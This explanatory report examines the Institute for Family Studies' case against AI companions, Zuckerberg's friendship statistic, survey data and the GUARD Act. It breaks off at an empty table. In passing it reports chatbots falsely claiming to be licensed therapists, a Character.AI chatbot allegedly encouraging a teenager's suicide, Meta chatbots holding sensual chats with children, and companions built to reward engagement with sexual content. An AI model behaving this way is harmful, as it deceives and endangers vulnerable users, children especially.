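# The Institute for Family Studies on AI Friends and Companionship

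## What did tech leaders say about AI friends, and who is the Institute for Family Studies?

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs, or a person uses, for an ongoing personal relationship. The term covers AI friends, which people turn to for company and emotional support without romance, and AI romantic companions, which simulate a boyfriend, girlfriend or spouse. A general assistant such as ChatGPT also counts if somebody uses it this way. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* cautions that findings about ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not tune for emotional support, may not apply to chatbots built for companionship.

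In spring 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, suggested that AI could provide some of the connection that Americans want but lack because they have few friends. The Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a US research and advocacy organisation that promotes marriage and family life, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that AI companions exploit loneliness and draw people away from human relationships, marriage and children. The two sides are not always discussing the same product, since Zuckerberg cited a statistic about friends, while most of the data IFS has gathered concern romantic partners.

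### What Zuckerberg said

The remarks come from *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, a podcast interview dated April 29, 2025. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, raised the subject. He observed that people already had meaningful relationships with AI therapists and AI friends, "maybe more", and asked how to keep such relationships healthy.

Zuckerberg began with the product design principle that people are smart and "know what's valuable in their lives". If an outsider thinks a user is doing something bad but the user finds it valuable, he said, the user is usually right and the outsider doesn't yet understand why. He acknowledged that bad things occasionally happen in a product and that designers should try to minimise them. He said people were already using Meta AI, the company's assistant, to prepare for hard conversations with a girlfriend or a boss, and he expected this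 to become more compelling as the AI learned more about them.

Zuckerberg then said that the average American has "fewer than three friends" and wants "meaningfully more", perhaps 15. Patel's transcript is lightly edited. Grabien's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI*, transcribed from the video, includes "I think" before both numbers. Zuckerberg named no source for either.

He said his "default" was that AI would "probably not" replace in-person connection. He considered physical connections better in many ways "when you can have them", but said people have less connection than they want and feel alone more than they would like. He expected the stigma around AI companionship to fade as society found words for why it was rational. He found the existing virtual therapists and girlfriends crude, often just a still image, and looked forward to lifelike avatars and an "always-on video chat with the AI".

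Zuckerberg's remarks were more hedged than the headlines they produced. He did not use the phrase "AI friends" in the exchange or claim that a chatbot is as good as a person. Still, he reasoned in market terms that people want more connection than they have, that a product can supply some of it, and that its users are the best judges of its worth. His qualification "when you can have them" covers people who have no one to see, but not people who could find company and might try less hard once they have a companion on their phone. He said what he expected on that point but gave no evidence for it.

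Patel, who called himself mostly optimistic, doubted that TikTok users would say they were happy with how much time they spend on it. He also worried about people "getting totally reward-hacked" by technology, meaning that a product triggers the feeling of reward without the good that normally comes with that feeling. Zuckerberg replied that people have a good sense of what they want, but this was what Patel had questioned. If use is a poor guide to what people value on reflection, Zuckerberg's design principle is much weaker.

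That spring, Zuckerberg also told the technology newsletter Stratechery that everyone should probably have a therapist and that an AI could serve those who have none, according to TheWrap's *Mark Zuckerberg*. In May, he predicted at the annual conference of the payments company Stripe that people will want "a system that gets to know them well" and understands them as their feed algorithms do, according to the transcript, Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*. Fortune (2025) linked this prediction to his remarks about friends, but at Stripe he was explaining how Meta's "personal AI" would differ from rivals' coding and productivity tools and did not mention loneliness.

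### Where the friendship figure comes from

Journalists who looked for the source of "fewer than three" suggested different surveys. The closest match in 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends* was a 2024 survey for the online therapy company Talkspace. It covered only men, who had an average of three close friends, two best friends and five "general" ones. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Envisions a Future Where Your Friends Are AI Chatbots* and Quartz both pointed to a 2023 Pew Research Center poll. The Pixel Envy blog post *Meta's A.I. Television* settled on a 2021 survey from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

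That last survey is a plausible origin. *The State of American Friendship* (Cox, 2021) reported that 49% of 2,019 American adults had three or fewer close friends, including 12% who had none. Another 36% had between four and nine, and 13% had ten or more.

But the 49% is the share of people with three close friends or fewer, not the average number of friends. If five people have two friends each and five have ten each, half of them have three or fewer, yet the average is six. Cox's figures rule out an average below three. Suppose everyone had the lowest number that their answer allows: none for the 12%, one for the 37% with one to three friends, four for the 36% and ten for the 13%. The average would be 0.37 × 1 + 0.36 × 4 + 0.13 × 10, or about 3.1, and the true figure must be higher. The median doesn't support Zuckerberg's claim either, since the person in the middle had three or four close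 friends.

Pew's numbers support much the same conclusion. According to Pew Research Center's *What does friendship look like in America?*, 8% of adults in July 2023 had no close friends, 53% had one to four and 38% had five or more. Quartz reports from the same poll that 40% had three or fewer, which leaves about 21% with exactly four. The lowest possible average is then about three. Only a very unusual population would have an average that low, because everyone with one to three close friends would need to have exactly one, and everyone with five or more would need to have exactly five.

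Both polls also asked about *close* friends, whereas Zuckerberg spoke of people one "would consider friends", which should give a larger number. How much the question matters is plain from work by Pennington, Hall and Holmstrom (2024), in *The American Friendship Project*. In 2022 they had adults say what makes someone a friend and then name up to seven people who fitted, and 58% named three or fewer. In 2023 they simply asked for a total, and 51% reported six or more. Americans did not double their circles in a year. (These were quota samples from an online panel, so the exact percentages deserve less trust than Cox's or Pew's.)

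The second half of the claim, the demand for 15 friends, has even less support. In Cox's survey, 51% were very or completely satisfied with how many friends they had, and 17% were dissatisfied. Pennington and colleagues found that over 75% were satisfied with the number, but more than 40% wished they were closer to the friends they had. Many people seem to lack closeness, and it is not obvious that an additional friend of any kind would provide it.

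The underlying worry still has some basis. Cox compared the 2021 answers with a 1990 Gallup poll, in which only 27% had three or fewer close friends and 3% had none. Pennington and colleagues note that other researchers dispute the decline and attribute some of it to changes in how pollsters ask the question. A fair version of Zuckerberg's statistic would be that about half of American adults have three or fewer close friends, and perhaps one in ten have none.

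### What the companies were selling

When Zuckerberg spoke to Patel, Meta was about to release a separate app for Meta AI, with an experimental voice mode built for natural conversation. He said almost a billion people a month used the assistant across Meta's apps. Meta's closest product to AI companions was AI Studio, where users had been making their own chatbot characters for about a year. 404 Media had just found chatbot "therapists" there that falsely claimed to be licensed, and it noted that Zuckerberg described the "handful of companies" offering virtual therapists and girlfriends as if Meta were not among them.

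Other companies had made companionship their whole product. Eugenia Kuyda's company Luka released Replika in 2017. It offers a single persistent character that can be a friend or, for paying users, a romantic partner. Kuyda has presented it as a remedy for loneliness, but she has also warned that companions built to maximise attention could do great harm. Character.AI, founded by two former Google engineers, lets people talk to characters written by other users. Noam Shazeer, a co-founder, said in 2023 that the technology would be very helpful to lonely or depressed people. The company faced two lawsuits by the time of Zuckerberg's interview, as Quartz noted. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

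Elon Musk's company xAI added companions to its Grok app in July 2025. The best known is Ani, a flirtatious anime-style woman who shows more affection as the user keeps talking. In August 2025 Musk claimed, without giving evidence, that AI of this sort would *raise* the birth rate and that xAI would program it to do so. He did not pitch Ani as a cure for loneliness.

Only some tech leaders offered AI companions as help for lonely people. Kuyda and Shazeer did, and Zuckerberg came close, but Musk sold romance and entertainment. To rebut the claim about loneliness, a critic has to show that the products fail to help or cause harm, which experiments can partly test. A critic of Musk's company, xAI, can object to its product without disproving any such claim. Some critics had products of their own to defend. In Fortune, Justin McLeod, the head of the dating app Hinge, likened AI friendship to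 fatty food.

Zuckerberg soon shifted his emphasis from AI as a supplement to human friendship to AI as an aid to it. In a July 2025 essay on "personal superintelligence", he described AI that would help people be better friends to those they care about. Meta's later changes to its characters mainly concerned minors. In August 2025 Reuters reported that internal guidelines had allowed Meta's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages. In October the company announced controls that would let parents switch off their teenagers' chats with AI characters. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it prepared a new version, but adults could still use them as before.

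### The Institute for Family Studies

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) says it exists to make marriages and families stronger and to improve children's lives, and that it does this through research and by taking part in public debate. It is based in Charlottesville, Virginia, and recently opened an office in Washington. InfluenceWatch's *Institute for Family Studies (IFS)* dates the institute's founding to 2009 and classes it as a right-of-center think tank, while IFS itself stresses that it is respected across the political spectrum. Its founder, Brad Wilcox, runs a programme to promote marriage, and Lyman Stone directs another on raising birth rates. Wendy Wang is director of research, and Carter Skeel has been executive director since 2025. IFS therefore comes to AI companions with a settled view that a good life usually includes marriage and children, and it says openly that it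 wants to change policy.

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) is a small organisation that has grown quickly. Cause IQ, which compiles tax filings, lists revenue of about $1.4 million in 2023 and grants from conservative donors such as the Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation. The institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) says supporters gave $2,975,405 that year. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, announced a recommended grant of $550,000 for an IFS project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI". The Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) describes the grant as a way of guiding AI development to protect human and family interests. The grant equals nearly a fifth of what supporters gave IFS in 2025. Readers should know that a funder with a position on AI now pays for part of this work, though that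 does not make IFS's findings wrong.

Michael Toscano directs the Family First Technology Initiative, which handles the IFS's work on AI. Toscano, previously the executive director of IFS, told Bullivant in *Putting Family First in Technology* that the initiative grew out of a 2019 meeting in Richmond, Virginia, where several dozen mothers named their children's "electronic addiction" as the biggest threat to their families. The initiative first pressed for age checks on pornography sites and for parental control over app stores and social media. In 2025 it turned to AI and joined the campaign against a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. In the annual report, Toscano says he judges any new technology by asking, "Does this change help or hurt families?"

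IFS had begun asking that question about AI companions before Zuckerberg's interview. In February 2025 it published "Counterfeit Connections", an article about AI romantic companions by Brian Willoughby and Jason Carroll. The article became one of IFS's ten most popular of the year.

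## What does IFS argue, and what does it want done?

IFS had made much of its case before Zuckerberg spoke to Patel, and its later essays are not written as replies to him. Grant Bailey, a research fellow, and Michael Toscano wrote the main one, *AI Lovers Are Coming, But We Don’t Have to Accept Them*, soon after xAI released its companions in July 2025. The essay names Zuckerberg in connection with sexual chatbots, citing leaked documents according to which he vetoed limits on sexual messaging, but it does not quote his remark about friends. In *AI Protections for Minors Will Help Us Beat China*, also published by IFS, outside writers Brad Littlejohn and Sam Hiner accuse Meta of "addicting youth to faux relationships" but do not quote the remark either.

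Another conservative group, the Family Research Council, responded directly in May 2025, when its news site, The Washington Stand, published the reactions of two commentators, Strachan and Hice. They argued that God made people for relationship, which AI cannot replicate, and that the platforms that had fractured human connection were now selling AI as the fix. Bailey and Toscano base their own argument on marriage, money and survey data.

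### Objections to the product

IFS's writers mostly assume that a chatbot's affection isn't real. Littlejohn and Hiner, for example, call it "faux empathy" without explaining why. The argument would be that a friend or spouse is valuable partly because they care about you and make sacrifices for you, which a chatbot can't do because it has no interests of its own to set aside. The Institute for Human Ecology, a research institute at the Catholic University of America, makes this case more directly in *AI Companions*, under the heading "Illusory Intimacy". Among IFS's writers, Bailey and Toscano come closest to it when they contrast "infertile machines" with human love, which "joins individuals and families together" and produces children. That contrast doesn't support a case against AI friends, since human friends don't have children together either.

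If both premises are true, an AI companion is a poor copy of a good relationship, and Zuckerberg had already conceded that in-person connection is better in many ways. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, in a piece excerpted in the Center for Practical Wisdom's *Wisdom in the News*, points out that a friendship "doesn't have to be ideal to be good for something". A companion can be fun, give useful advice or help someone become a better conversationalist with human friends. But Tiberius also considers a world in which chatbots replace human relationships a dystopia. The lack of reciprocity matters for policy mainly if people give up human relationships for AI companions, and analyzing what friendship is can't settle whether they do.

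The argument about profit is a more serious challenge to Zuckerberg because it casts doubt on his principle that users know what is good for them. A company earns more when its users grow attached, and it can design a companion's personality to produce that attachment, which a lonely person will find hard to resist. If all that is right, someone's continued use of a companion is weak evidence that it does them good. Bailey and Toscano's example is xAI's anime character, which strips to lingerie as a reward for engagement. Littlejohn and Hiner write of an "addiction economy" in which money and talent go to whatever pays soonest. The worry extends beyond conservatives. In the week of Zuckerberg's interview, Axios' *In Meta's AI future, your friends are bots* (2025) asked whose interest a chatbot serves when it has access to details of a user's life and its owner depends on increasing the time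 people spend with it.

But an incentive shows only what a company has reason to do. Restaurants and novelists also profit when customers return, which doesn't show that the customers have lost control. IFS would need evidence that particular features keep people talking longer than they would like on reflection. A character that undresses in return for attention is a good candidate. It is less clear what the equivalent would be in a general assistant used for company. The argument supports rules about design at least as well as it supports a ban.

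Toscano also objects to what companions do to a person's character. In the Future of Life Institute's May 2026 interview, *Why AI Chatbots Are a Rival to the Family*, he discussed why a chatbot's "infinite patience" can harm children's growth. (The Future of Life Institute announced its grant to IFS two months later.) The familiar argument is that children learn to get on with people by dealing with friends who get bored, disagree and want a turn. A companion that never tires makes none of these demands, so a child who spends many hours with one gets less practice. Littlejohn and Hiner go further, predicting with certainty that children who become dependent on AI "will lose their abilities to communicate, regulate emotions, and exercise basic critical thinking".

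In the Institute for Family Studies' *AI Chatbots for Kids*, Emily Harrison, a writer on digital media and the family, argues that children are still learning to tell fact from fiction until adolescence, and that parents' usual warnings about strangers won't work on a child who believes the chatbot is a friend. She says a child's imagination and experience set the limits of an imaginary friend, whereas parents cannot find out what material a company used to train its chatbot. She also warns that older children may treat the chatbot as a diary and later find that they cannot take back what they told it.

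All of this concerns children. Adults have already learned how to deal with people. They might get out of practice, but IFS's writers do not make that case, so their argument does not apply to the adults Zuckerberg was talking about. Even for young people, the effect could go the other way. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of technology, argues that young people use companions to practise social skills under less pressure. The Institute for Human Ecology, which is critical of the current products, accepts that companions could serve this purpose with proper guardrails. Whether a child is using a companion to practise or to avoid people probably depends on whether the child then goes and talks to someone.

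### Objections from the state of marriage

Bailey and Toscano predict that AI lovers will find their biggest markets "where human relationships have become weak and thin". Marriage has become so fragile among poorer and working-class Americans that some places are "marriage deserts". In the IFS survey, 64% of single young adults on low incomes objected to AI partners, compared with 80% of affluent ones. Bailey and Toscano conclude from this that the collapse of marriage is an "open wound that AI companies will exploit". According to the Colson Center's *Kids from Strong Families Less Likely to Fall in Love with Robots*, an earlier IFS analysis found that belief in AI relationships was concentrated among people whose human relationships were absent or broken, and among those who already turned to digital substitutes such as pornography.

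Nearly two-thirds of the low-income group still objected, however, and weaker objection doesn't establish demand. Bailey and Toscano cite usage figures, including Character.AI's tens of millions of monthly users, but none that compare poorer users with richer ones. They also report that poorer respondents were more likely to see AI as a destructive force, which would be odd if they were a promising market. They call this a contradiction that is "not hard to explain" and attribute it to the weakness of marriage, but income groups differ in many other ways, including education. If broken relationships lead people to companions, then the companions are partly a symptom. Taking them away would not repair those relationships, and some users might be left with what Fair Observer's *Ceci N’Est Pas Une Amie, But Loneliness Is Real* (2026) calls "no connection at all". To show that the companions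 are also exploitative, IFS has to return to its argument about profit.

IFS also argues the reverse, that AI could contribute to the decline of marriage. The boldest version of this argument is in *Protecting the Family in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a brief to the White House by Toscano and Hayden (2025). They cite IFS's finding that a quarter of Americans aged 18 to 39 believe AI could replace real-life relationships, and call this belief a "despairing view". They say the desire to marry and have children is directly connected to hope for the future, so the belief could have a devastating effect on marriage rates and therefore on births.

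Only the first step in that chain is a measurement. A person who says AI has the potential to replace romance is making a forecast, perhaps about other people. Some may be enthusiasts, and others may be happily married and worried about their children. Toscano and Hayden's endnote to the passage cites the same survey of beliefs, not research on hope and marriage, and they present no data on whether people who hold this belief are less inclined to marry. A pollster could easily find out by asking the same people whether they want to marry and then following them for some years. Even if there were a clear link, a run of bad luck in dating might cause both the gloom about AI and the doubts about marriage.

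The Institute for Family Studies essay *Robots Aren't Just Coming For Your Jobs But For Your Relationships, Too* suggests that AI may become "a competitor in the dating market" and aggravate the growth of single parenthood and the fall in births. It even compares AI to the Sexual Revolution. This is a claim of displacement, meaning that time and feeling given to an AI companion reduce a person's human relationships, and researchers can test it. The essay offers only opinions and a very small group of users, the 1% of adults under 40 who had an AI friend. The family trends it cites began decades before anyone could chat with an AI companion, so they cannot show that companions have any effect. Musk's opposite prediction about births has no better support.

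### The brief to the White House

Toscano and IFS policy analyst Hayden wrote their brief in March 2025, after the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain and before Zuckerberg's interview. They begin by arguing that federal research helped create the smartphone and that the government then left parents to cope with screen addiction and easy access to pornography. They want officials to act earlier on AI, before harmful products are established.

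IFS mostly proposes new bodies and procedures inside the government. A President's Council on Technology and the Family would advise on how technology could strengthen families and encourage people to form them. Agencies that fund or regulate AI would carry out regular family impact assessments, using questions from a 1999 law, such as whether a project strengthens or erodes family stability and parental authority. Federal committees on AI would include people with expertise on families. The brief's longest list of proposals covers aid and retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation, with truck drivers as the main example. IFS's reason for including these is that men with good jobs are more likely to marry.

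The last recommendation is to protect minors from AI-related harms, including chatbots that companies market as "friends" or "romantic partners". Toscano and Hayden cite the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who, they write, killed himself after encouragement from a Character.AI chatbot. Under the same heading they make the brief's heaviest proposal, which would apply to adults as well. They say AI sexual or romantic companions "should not be permitted to come to market in the United States". They call such products predatory, but the only argument they develop for keeping them from adults is IFS's weakest, that belief leads to despair and despair to fewer marriages.

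Toscano and Hayden ask for no such ban on AI friends for adults. Even if Congress had enacted everything in the brief, Meta could still have sold adults the kind of companionship Zuckerberg described. This is probably because an AI girlfriend competes with marriage, while an AI friend does not obviously do so. But the profit argument applies to both. The two would also be hard to tell apart in practice, and the brief does not define a romantic companion. Replika serves as both friend and romantic partner, and people can coax a general assistant into a romantic role. A ban on selling AI girlfriends would not cover the assistant, and a ban on any chatbot capable of romance would cover most of the industry.

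The AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025 included help for workers displaced by AI, but not the council on the family or a ban on romantic companions. IFS has not withdrawn the proposals, and the page for its *Family First Technology Initiative* still listed the brief in late November 2026.

### The GUARD Act

IFS has since backed the GUARD Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced in autumn 2025. It would bar companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18, require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator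 Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. A House version appeared the same day, according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. The bill had not become law by November 10, when CBN News' *Parents Should Warn Kids About Robot 'Stranger Danger' After Chatbot Suicide Coaching* (2026) reported that children's advocates still hoped Congress would act.

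The bill would take AI companions away only from minors, so it covers fewer people than the ban in the brief. But it covers more kinds of product, since minors would lose AI friends as well as romantic companions. ITIF describes the companions the bill covers as chatbots that companies design to show empathy, ask personal questions and provide emotional support. Littlejohn and Hiner, who favour the bill, wrote that it would cover ChatGPT as it was at the time.

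Hayden defended the GUARD Act in spring 2026 in Compact's *The Emerging AI Policy Consensus*, arguing mainly that it closes a loophole. California's law on companion chatbots protects users "known to be minors", and New Hampshire's makes companies liable for endangering a child, but neither specifies how a company should determine a user's age. A company that never asks is therefore hard to hold responsible. The GUARD Act would require companies to check users' ages. Hayden also cites an IFS report on the AI laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025, which found broad agreement among them rather than the confusing "patchwork" that the industry complains of. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns of such a patchwork, pointing to nearly 100 state chatbot bills. Ambrose is counting bills, many of which may never pass, whereas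 Hayden counted enacted laws and found that eight states had passed laws on chatbots by the end of 2025.

### Free speech and adult choice

Critics have focused mostly on the GUARD Act, though some of their objections apply more strongly to a ban for adults. ITIF expects the bill to fail in court because it restricts a wide range of speech and is not "content-neutral", meaning that it applies to a chatbot because of what the chatbot says. American courts usually judge such laws most strictly. A ban on romantic companions would depend on content even more plainly, since software that could legally explain a tax form would become illegal if it professed love.

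A company cannot keep minors out without checking everyone's age, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained in a statement quoted by Townhall. The foundation added that the bill would force adults to give up their privacy. The libertarian Cato Institute called the age checks "risky" for all users, and ITIF says teenagers find many of them easy to get around.

IFS's writers respond by citing *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the June 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. Littlejohn and Hiner take it to mean that age checks belong online as much as in a shop, and call the technology "cheap, easy, secure, and effective". The ruling does refute the claim that such checks are always unconstitutional. But the Texas law dealt with sexual material that is obscene for minors, and adults could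 still see it after proving their age. The decision is good support for keeping children away from sexual chatbots. It leaves open whether Congress may keep a 16-year-old from a chatbot that is kind but not sexual, and it does not support the proposal to deny romantic AI companions to adults.

Some chatbot output may also not count as protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing the lawsuit over Setzer's death, declined to hold at that early stage that Character.AI's output was speech. If other courts take that view, ITIF's objection would be much weaker.

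The lack of parental consent in the GUARD Act is a more awkward problem for IFS. ITIF complains that the bill has no provision for it, so a mother who thinks a companion would help her shy 16-year-old could not allow it. IFS has campaigned for years to give parents more control over their children's technology, and the impact assessment in its own brief includes whether a measure erodes parents' authority. By that test, the bill erodes the authority of at least those parents who would allow a companion. Hayden's article does not address this. ITIF and Ambrose would prefer better parental controls, more openness about what companions discuss with children, and safeguards against known harms.

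The objection to a ban is simpler for adults. Their needs differ, they usually know more about their own circumstances than legislators do, and overriding their choices has a downside even when they choose badly. Someone who accepts this could still support a ban, but would want solid evidence of harm first.

Bailey and Toscano make their best argument by quoting the technologist Jaron Lanier, who writes that once AI lovers become even slightly normal, "the way you live will be changed", whether or not you have one. If enough single people stop dating, those who want a human partner will have fewer people to meet. That would affect others, so an appeal to personal choice is not a sufficient reply. But people who stay single for any other reason also shrink the dating pool, and few Americans would let the government forbid that, so the strength of the argument depends heavily on how large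 the effect is.

Bailey and Toscano do not estimate it. Instead, they appeal to the 74% of young Americans in their survey who find AI romance uncomfortable or unethical, and urge them to "just say 'no'" loudly enough for politicians to hear. Those people can already avoid it by not downloading the app, while a ban would make the decision for everyone else too.

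## What do the IFS surveys show?

IFS relies mainly on two surveys of its own. In 2024 it polled adults under 40, mostly about their attitudes to AI. In 2026 it and the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University surveyed young adults who already had a real-life partner. Only the 2024 poll included questions about AI friends.

### The 2024 poll

From May 20 to June 7, 2024, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 39 and weighted the answers to match the population of that age. *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships* (Wang and Toscano, 2024) reported the results that November.

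YouGov asked how people felt about having an AI friend, "either in the form of a robot or virtual entity", that would simulate human interaction and provide emotional support. Only 1% already had one, and another 10% were open to it. Most (57%) were uncomfortable with the idea or against it for ethical or social reasons, and 32% had mixed feelings or were unsure. Wang and Toscano see this last group as possible future users, though they could just as easily become opponents.

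The 57% probably includes some people who are not very hostile. One answer was "I am not comfortable with the idea and prefer human relationships", which combines two opinions. Zuckerberg, who thinks AI can supply some connection but that human company is better in many ways, would agree only with the second.

Wang and Toscano found no significant difference in openness to AI friends between single and married people, which suggests that people don't want AI friends because they lack a spouse. Income and education made no significant difference either. Time online mattered more, as 16% of those who spent over six hours a day online outside work and study were open to an AI friend or had one, compared with 9% of the rest.

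The 1% figure is also out of date. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots such as ChatGPT. Gallup found that 33% of young people in an international study had an AI companion, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Some of the gap exists because both descriptions are broader than "I already have an AI friend".

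YouGov asked respondents about AI romance only if they were neither married nor living with a partner. Wang and Toscano call this group unpartnered, but it includes people with a boyfriend or girlfriend who lives elsewhere. Of the whole group, 7% were open to an AI romantic partner (including the fewer than 1% who had one), 71% were uncomfortable or opposed, and 22% had mixed feelings or were unsure. Some of the 71% may have answered that way because they were happy with the person they were dating.

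All respondents said how likely they thought it was that AI girlfriends and boyfriends "have the potential to replace real-life romantic relationships". The headline figure is the quarter who thought it likely, including those who answered "somewhat likely". The question did not specify whether AI would replace romance for a few isolated people or for most of the population.

### Income, pornography and family background

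Bailey and Toscano stress that low-income singles were less opposed to AI romance than affluent singles, but low-income singles were hardly more open to it. According to the Institute for Family Studies, 8% of singles earning under $40,000 were open to an AI partner, compared with 7% of all singles. Since 64% of the low earners were opposed, about 28% must have been undecided, so the income groups differ mostly in how certain they were.

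Views on AI companions differed more clearly by pornography use. Among unpartnered people who watched it daily, just over 10% were open to AI romance, twice the share among those who rarely or never watched. Daily viewers were also more open to AI friends (21% against 8%) and more likely to think AI could replace romance (35% against 20%). These percentages come from small groups. IFS estimates that about one in ten adults under 40 watch pornography daily, which would be about 200 people in this sample. Only the unpartnered among them answered the question about romance, so the 10% who were open to it would be at most about 20 people.

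Wang and Toscano's conclusion refers to people with "a pornography addiction", but the survey measured how often people watched pornography, not whether they were addicted. They also looked at one characteristic at a time. Heavy viewers may spend more time online in general or be lonelier, and either could explain why they are more open even to nonsexual AI friends.

A later analysis of the same data, the Institute for Family Studies' *Young Adults From Intact Families Are Less Comfortable With AI Relationships*, compared people whose parents were married when they were 16 with everyone else. Those from married families were more often against AI friends (61% against 52%) and, if unpartnered, against AI romance (75% against 66%). The analysts had also expected them to be less open to AI relationships, but reported that this "did not bear out". They suggest that growing up with two married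 parents gets a child used to people being physically present. Money could also explain the difference, since married parents tend to be better off and affluent respondents were more opposed to AI romance.

### How IFS has used the numbers

IFS's writers have sometimes claimed more than these answers support. In an IFS essay, Bailey and Toscano write that 74% of "young Americans" oppose AI romance. In the original report, that figure is for unpartnered members of Generation Z, then aged 18 to 27. The figure for all unpartnered respondents was 71%, and the survey did not ask married people the question. The difference between the two figures is small, but by the end the essay refers to "the 3-out-of-4 Americans who don't want AI lovers", a group that includes tens of millions of people over 40, whom YouGov did not interview.

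In their brief to the White House, Toscano and Hayden write that a quarter of young adults believe AI could replace "real-world relationships", but YouGov's question was only about romantic relationships. The broader phrase includes friends and family, which makes the result seem to apply to AI friends too. Wang and Toscano make a similar mistake in the conclusion of their report. They treat the 1% with an AI friend as the start of a world in which "humans engage romantically with machines", although the survey question described a friend who gives emotional support.

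The errors about disadvantaged groups matter more, because the argument that AI companies will exploit weak marriages depends on those claims. Bailey and Toscano write that lower-income Americans "believe more strongly that AI relationships are coming". They give no figure, and Wang and Toscano had found that income made no significant difference to whether people thought AI could replace romance. Toscano and Hayden write that people who grew up without married parents are "much more likely" to welcome AI friends and partners. They cite the family-background analysis IFS had published a month earlier, which found no meaningful difference in openness.

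Bailey and Toscano also say that people open to AI lovers are three times more likely to be "completely dissatisfied" with life. That could well be true, but they don't give the percentages. Even if all 2,000 respondents had been unpartnered, only about 140 would have been open to an AI partner, and fewer still must have chosen the most extreme answer about their lives. The poll also doesn't show whether AI companions would make such people more or less satisfied.

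### The Wheatley Institute's 2025 survey

The Wheatley Institute got much higher numbers by asking about behaviour. IFS's *Counterfeit Connections*, by Willoughby and Carroll, both senior fellows at IFS, summarises the Wheatley survey of nearly 3,000 adults. The survey found that 19% had at some point chatted with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner. Among adults aged 30 or under, the figures were 31% of men and 23% of women.

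This is compatible with IFS's finding that fewer than 1% of unpartnered adults had an AI partner, because trying a chatbot once is very different from having a relationship with one. The Wheatley survey also included married people. *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* (Dolan, 2025) describes the version published in an academic journal, which found that people in committed relationships were *more* likely than single people to have used romantic chatbots. That does not fit well with the idea that men turn to AI girlfriends because they cannot find real ones.

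The survey also linked AI companions to poor mental health. Over 60% of women who used AI for romantic or sexual purposes were at risk of depression, compared with 41% of other women, according to Content Engine's *Virtual Valentines*. Willoughby and Carroll call the link strong. But Dolan reports that users scored only slightly higher on depression and slightly lower on life satisfaction once the researchers had adjusted for age, sex, religious attendance and social media use.

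Willoughby told Dolan that the team had found "no evidence that AI use is helping people feel less alone or isolated". A survey that measured people only once could hardly have produced such evidence. If an AI companion reduced a man's loneliness from 9 out of 10 to 7, he would still look lonelier in the survey than a non-user who scored 5.

### "Secret Soulmates"

IFS and the Wheatley Institute published their joint survey, *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), in May 2026. It covered 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were in a committed relationship (dating, engaged or married). The respondents came from online panels, with quotas for sex, region and race. But about 15% described themselves as mostly or completely homosexual and another 17% as bisexual, well above what national surveys usually find, so the survey's percentages may not apply to young couples in general.

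In the sample, 15% "often" chatted with an AI companion that acts like a committed romantic partner, and another 34% had tried it. The survey did not define "often", but the researchers take it to mean at least once a month. Men did it somewhat more than women, and married people (17%) more than people who were dating (13%). ChatGPT was the most common platform, ahead of specialised companion apps.

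Of those who used romantic companions, 54% said they did so to replace specific human relationships, and 68% said the companions enhanced their human relationships. The 54% figure is the closest the survey comes to direct evidence of displacement, but respondents did not have to say which relationship they meant or whether it still existed. A woman who talks to a chatbot because her best friend moved away could truthfully give the same answer as a man who has stopped talking to his wife.

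Secrecy was common, though less so than the title suggests. Among regular users, 30% said their partner knew nothing about their use, and 25% said their partner knew only part of it. The partners of the other 45% or so apparently knew everything. Deseret News (2026) nevertheless reported that one in seven partnered young adults has a "secret and frequent romantic attachment" to a chatbot.

In the summary, Willoughby and colleagues write that 69% of users thought it important that their partner not learn the full extent of their use. In the body of the report, this figure, the most quoted one on secrecy, refers only to frequent users who were hiding their use. If about 55% of regular users were hiding something, then roughly 38% of all regular users felt this way, or 6% of the whole sample. The share of regular users who found it easier to discuss feelings with the AI than with people also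 differs between the summary and the body (68% in one, 88% in the other), and the researchers do not explain why.

### What the 46% means

In Willoughby and colleagues' sample, 9%, or about 220 people, both chatted often and role-played often with an AI companion. After adjusting for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance, these heavy users were more likely than everyone else, including occasional users, to be highly satisfied with their real-life relationship, but less likely to have a highly stable one or good communication.

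The researchers write that regular use lowered the "likelihood" of a stable relationship by 46% and of high-quality communication by 40%. The Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* repeats both figures in the same terms. The researchers' own predicted percentages show that these are falls in the *odds*, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't.

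| Share with a high-quality relationship | Everyone else | Heavy users | Difference in points | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
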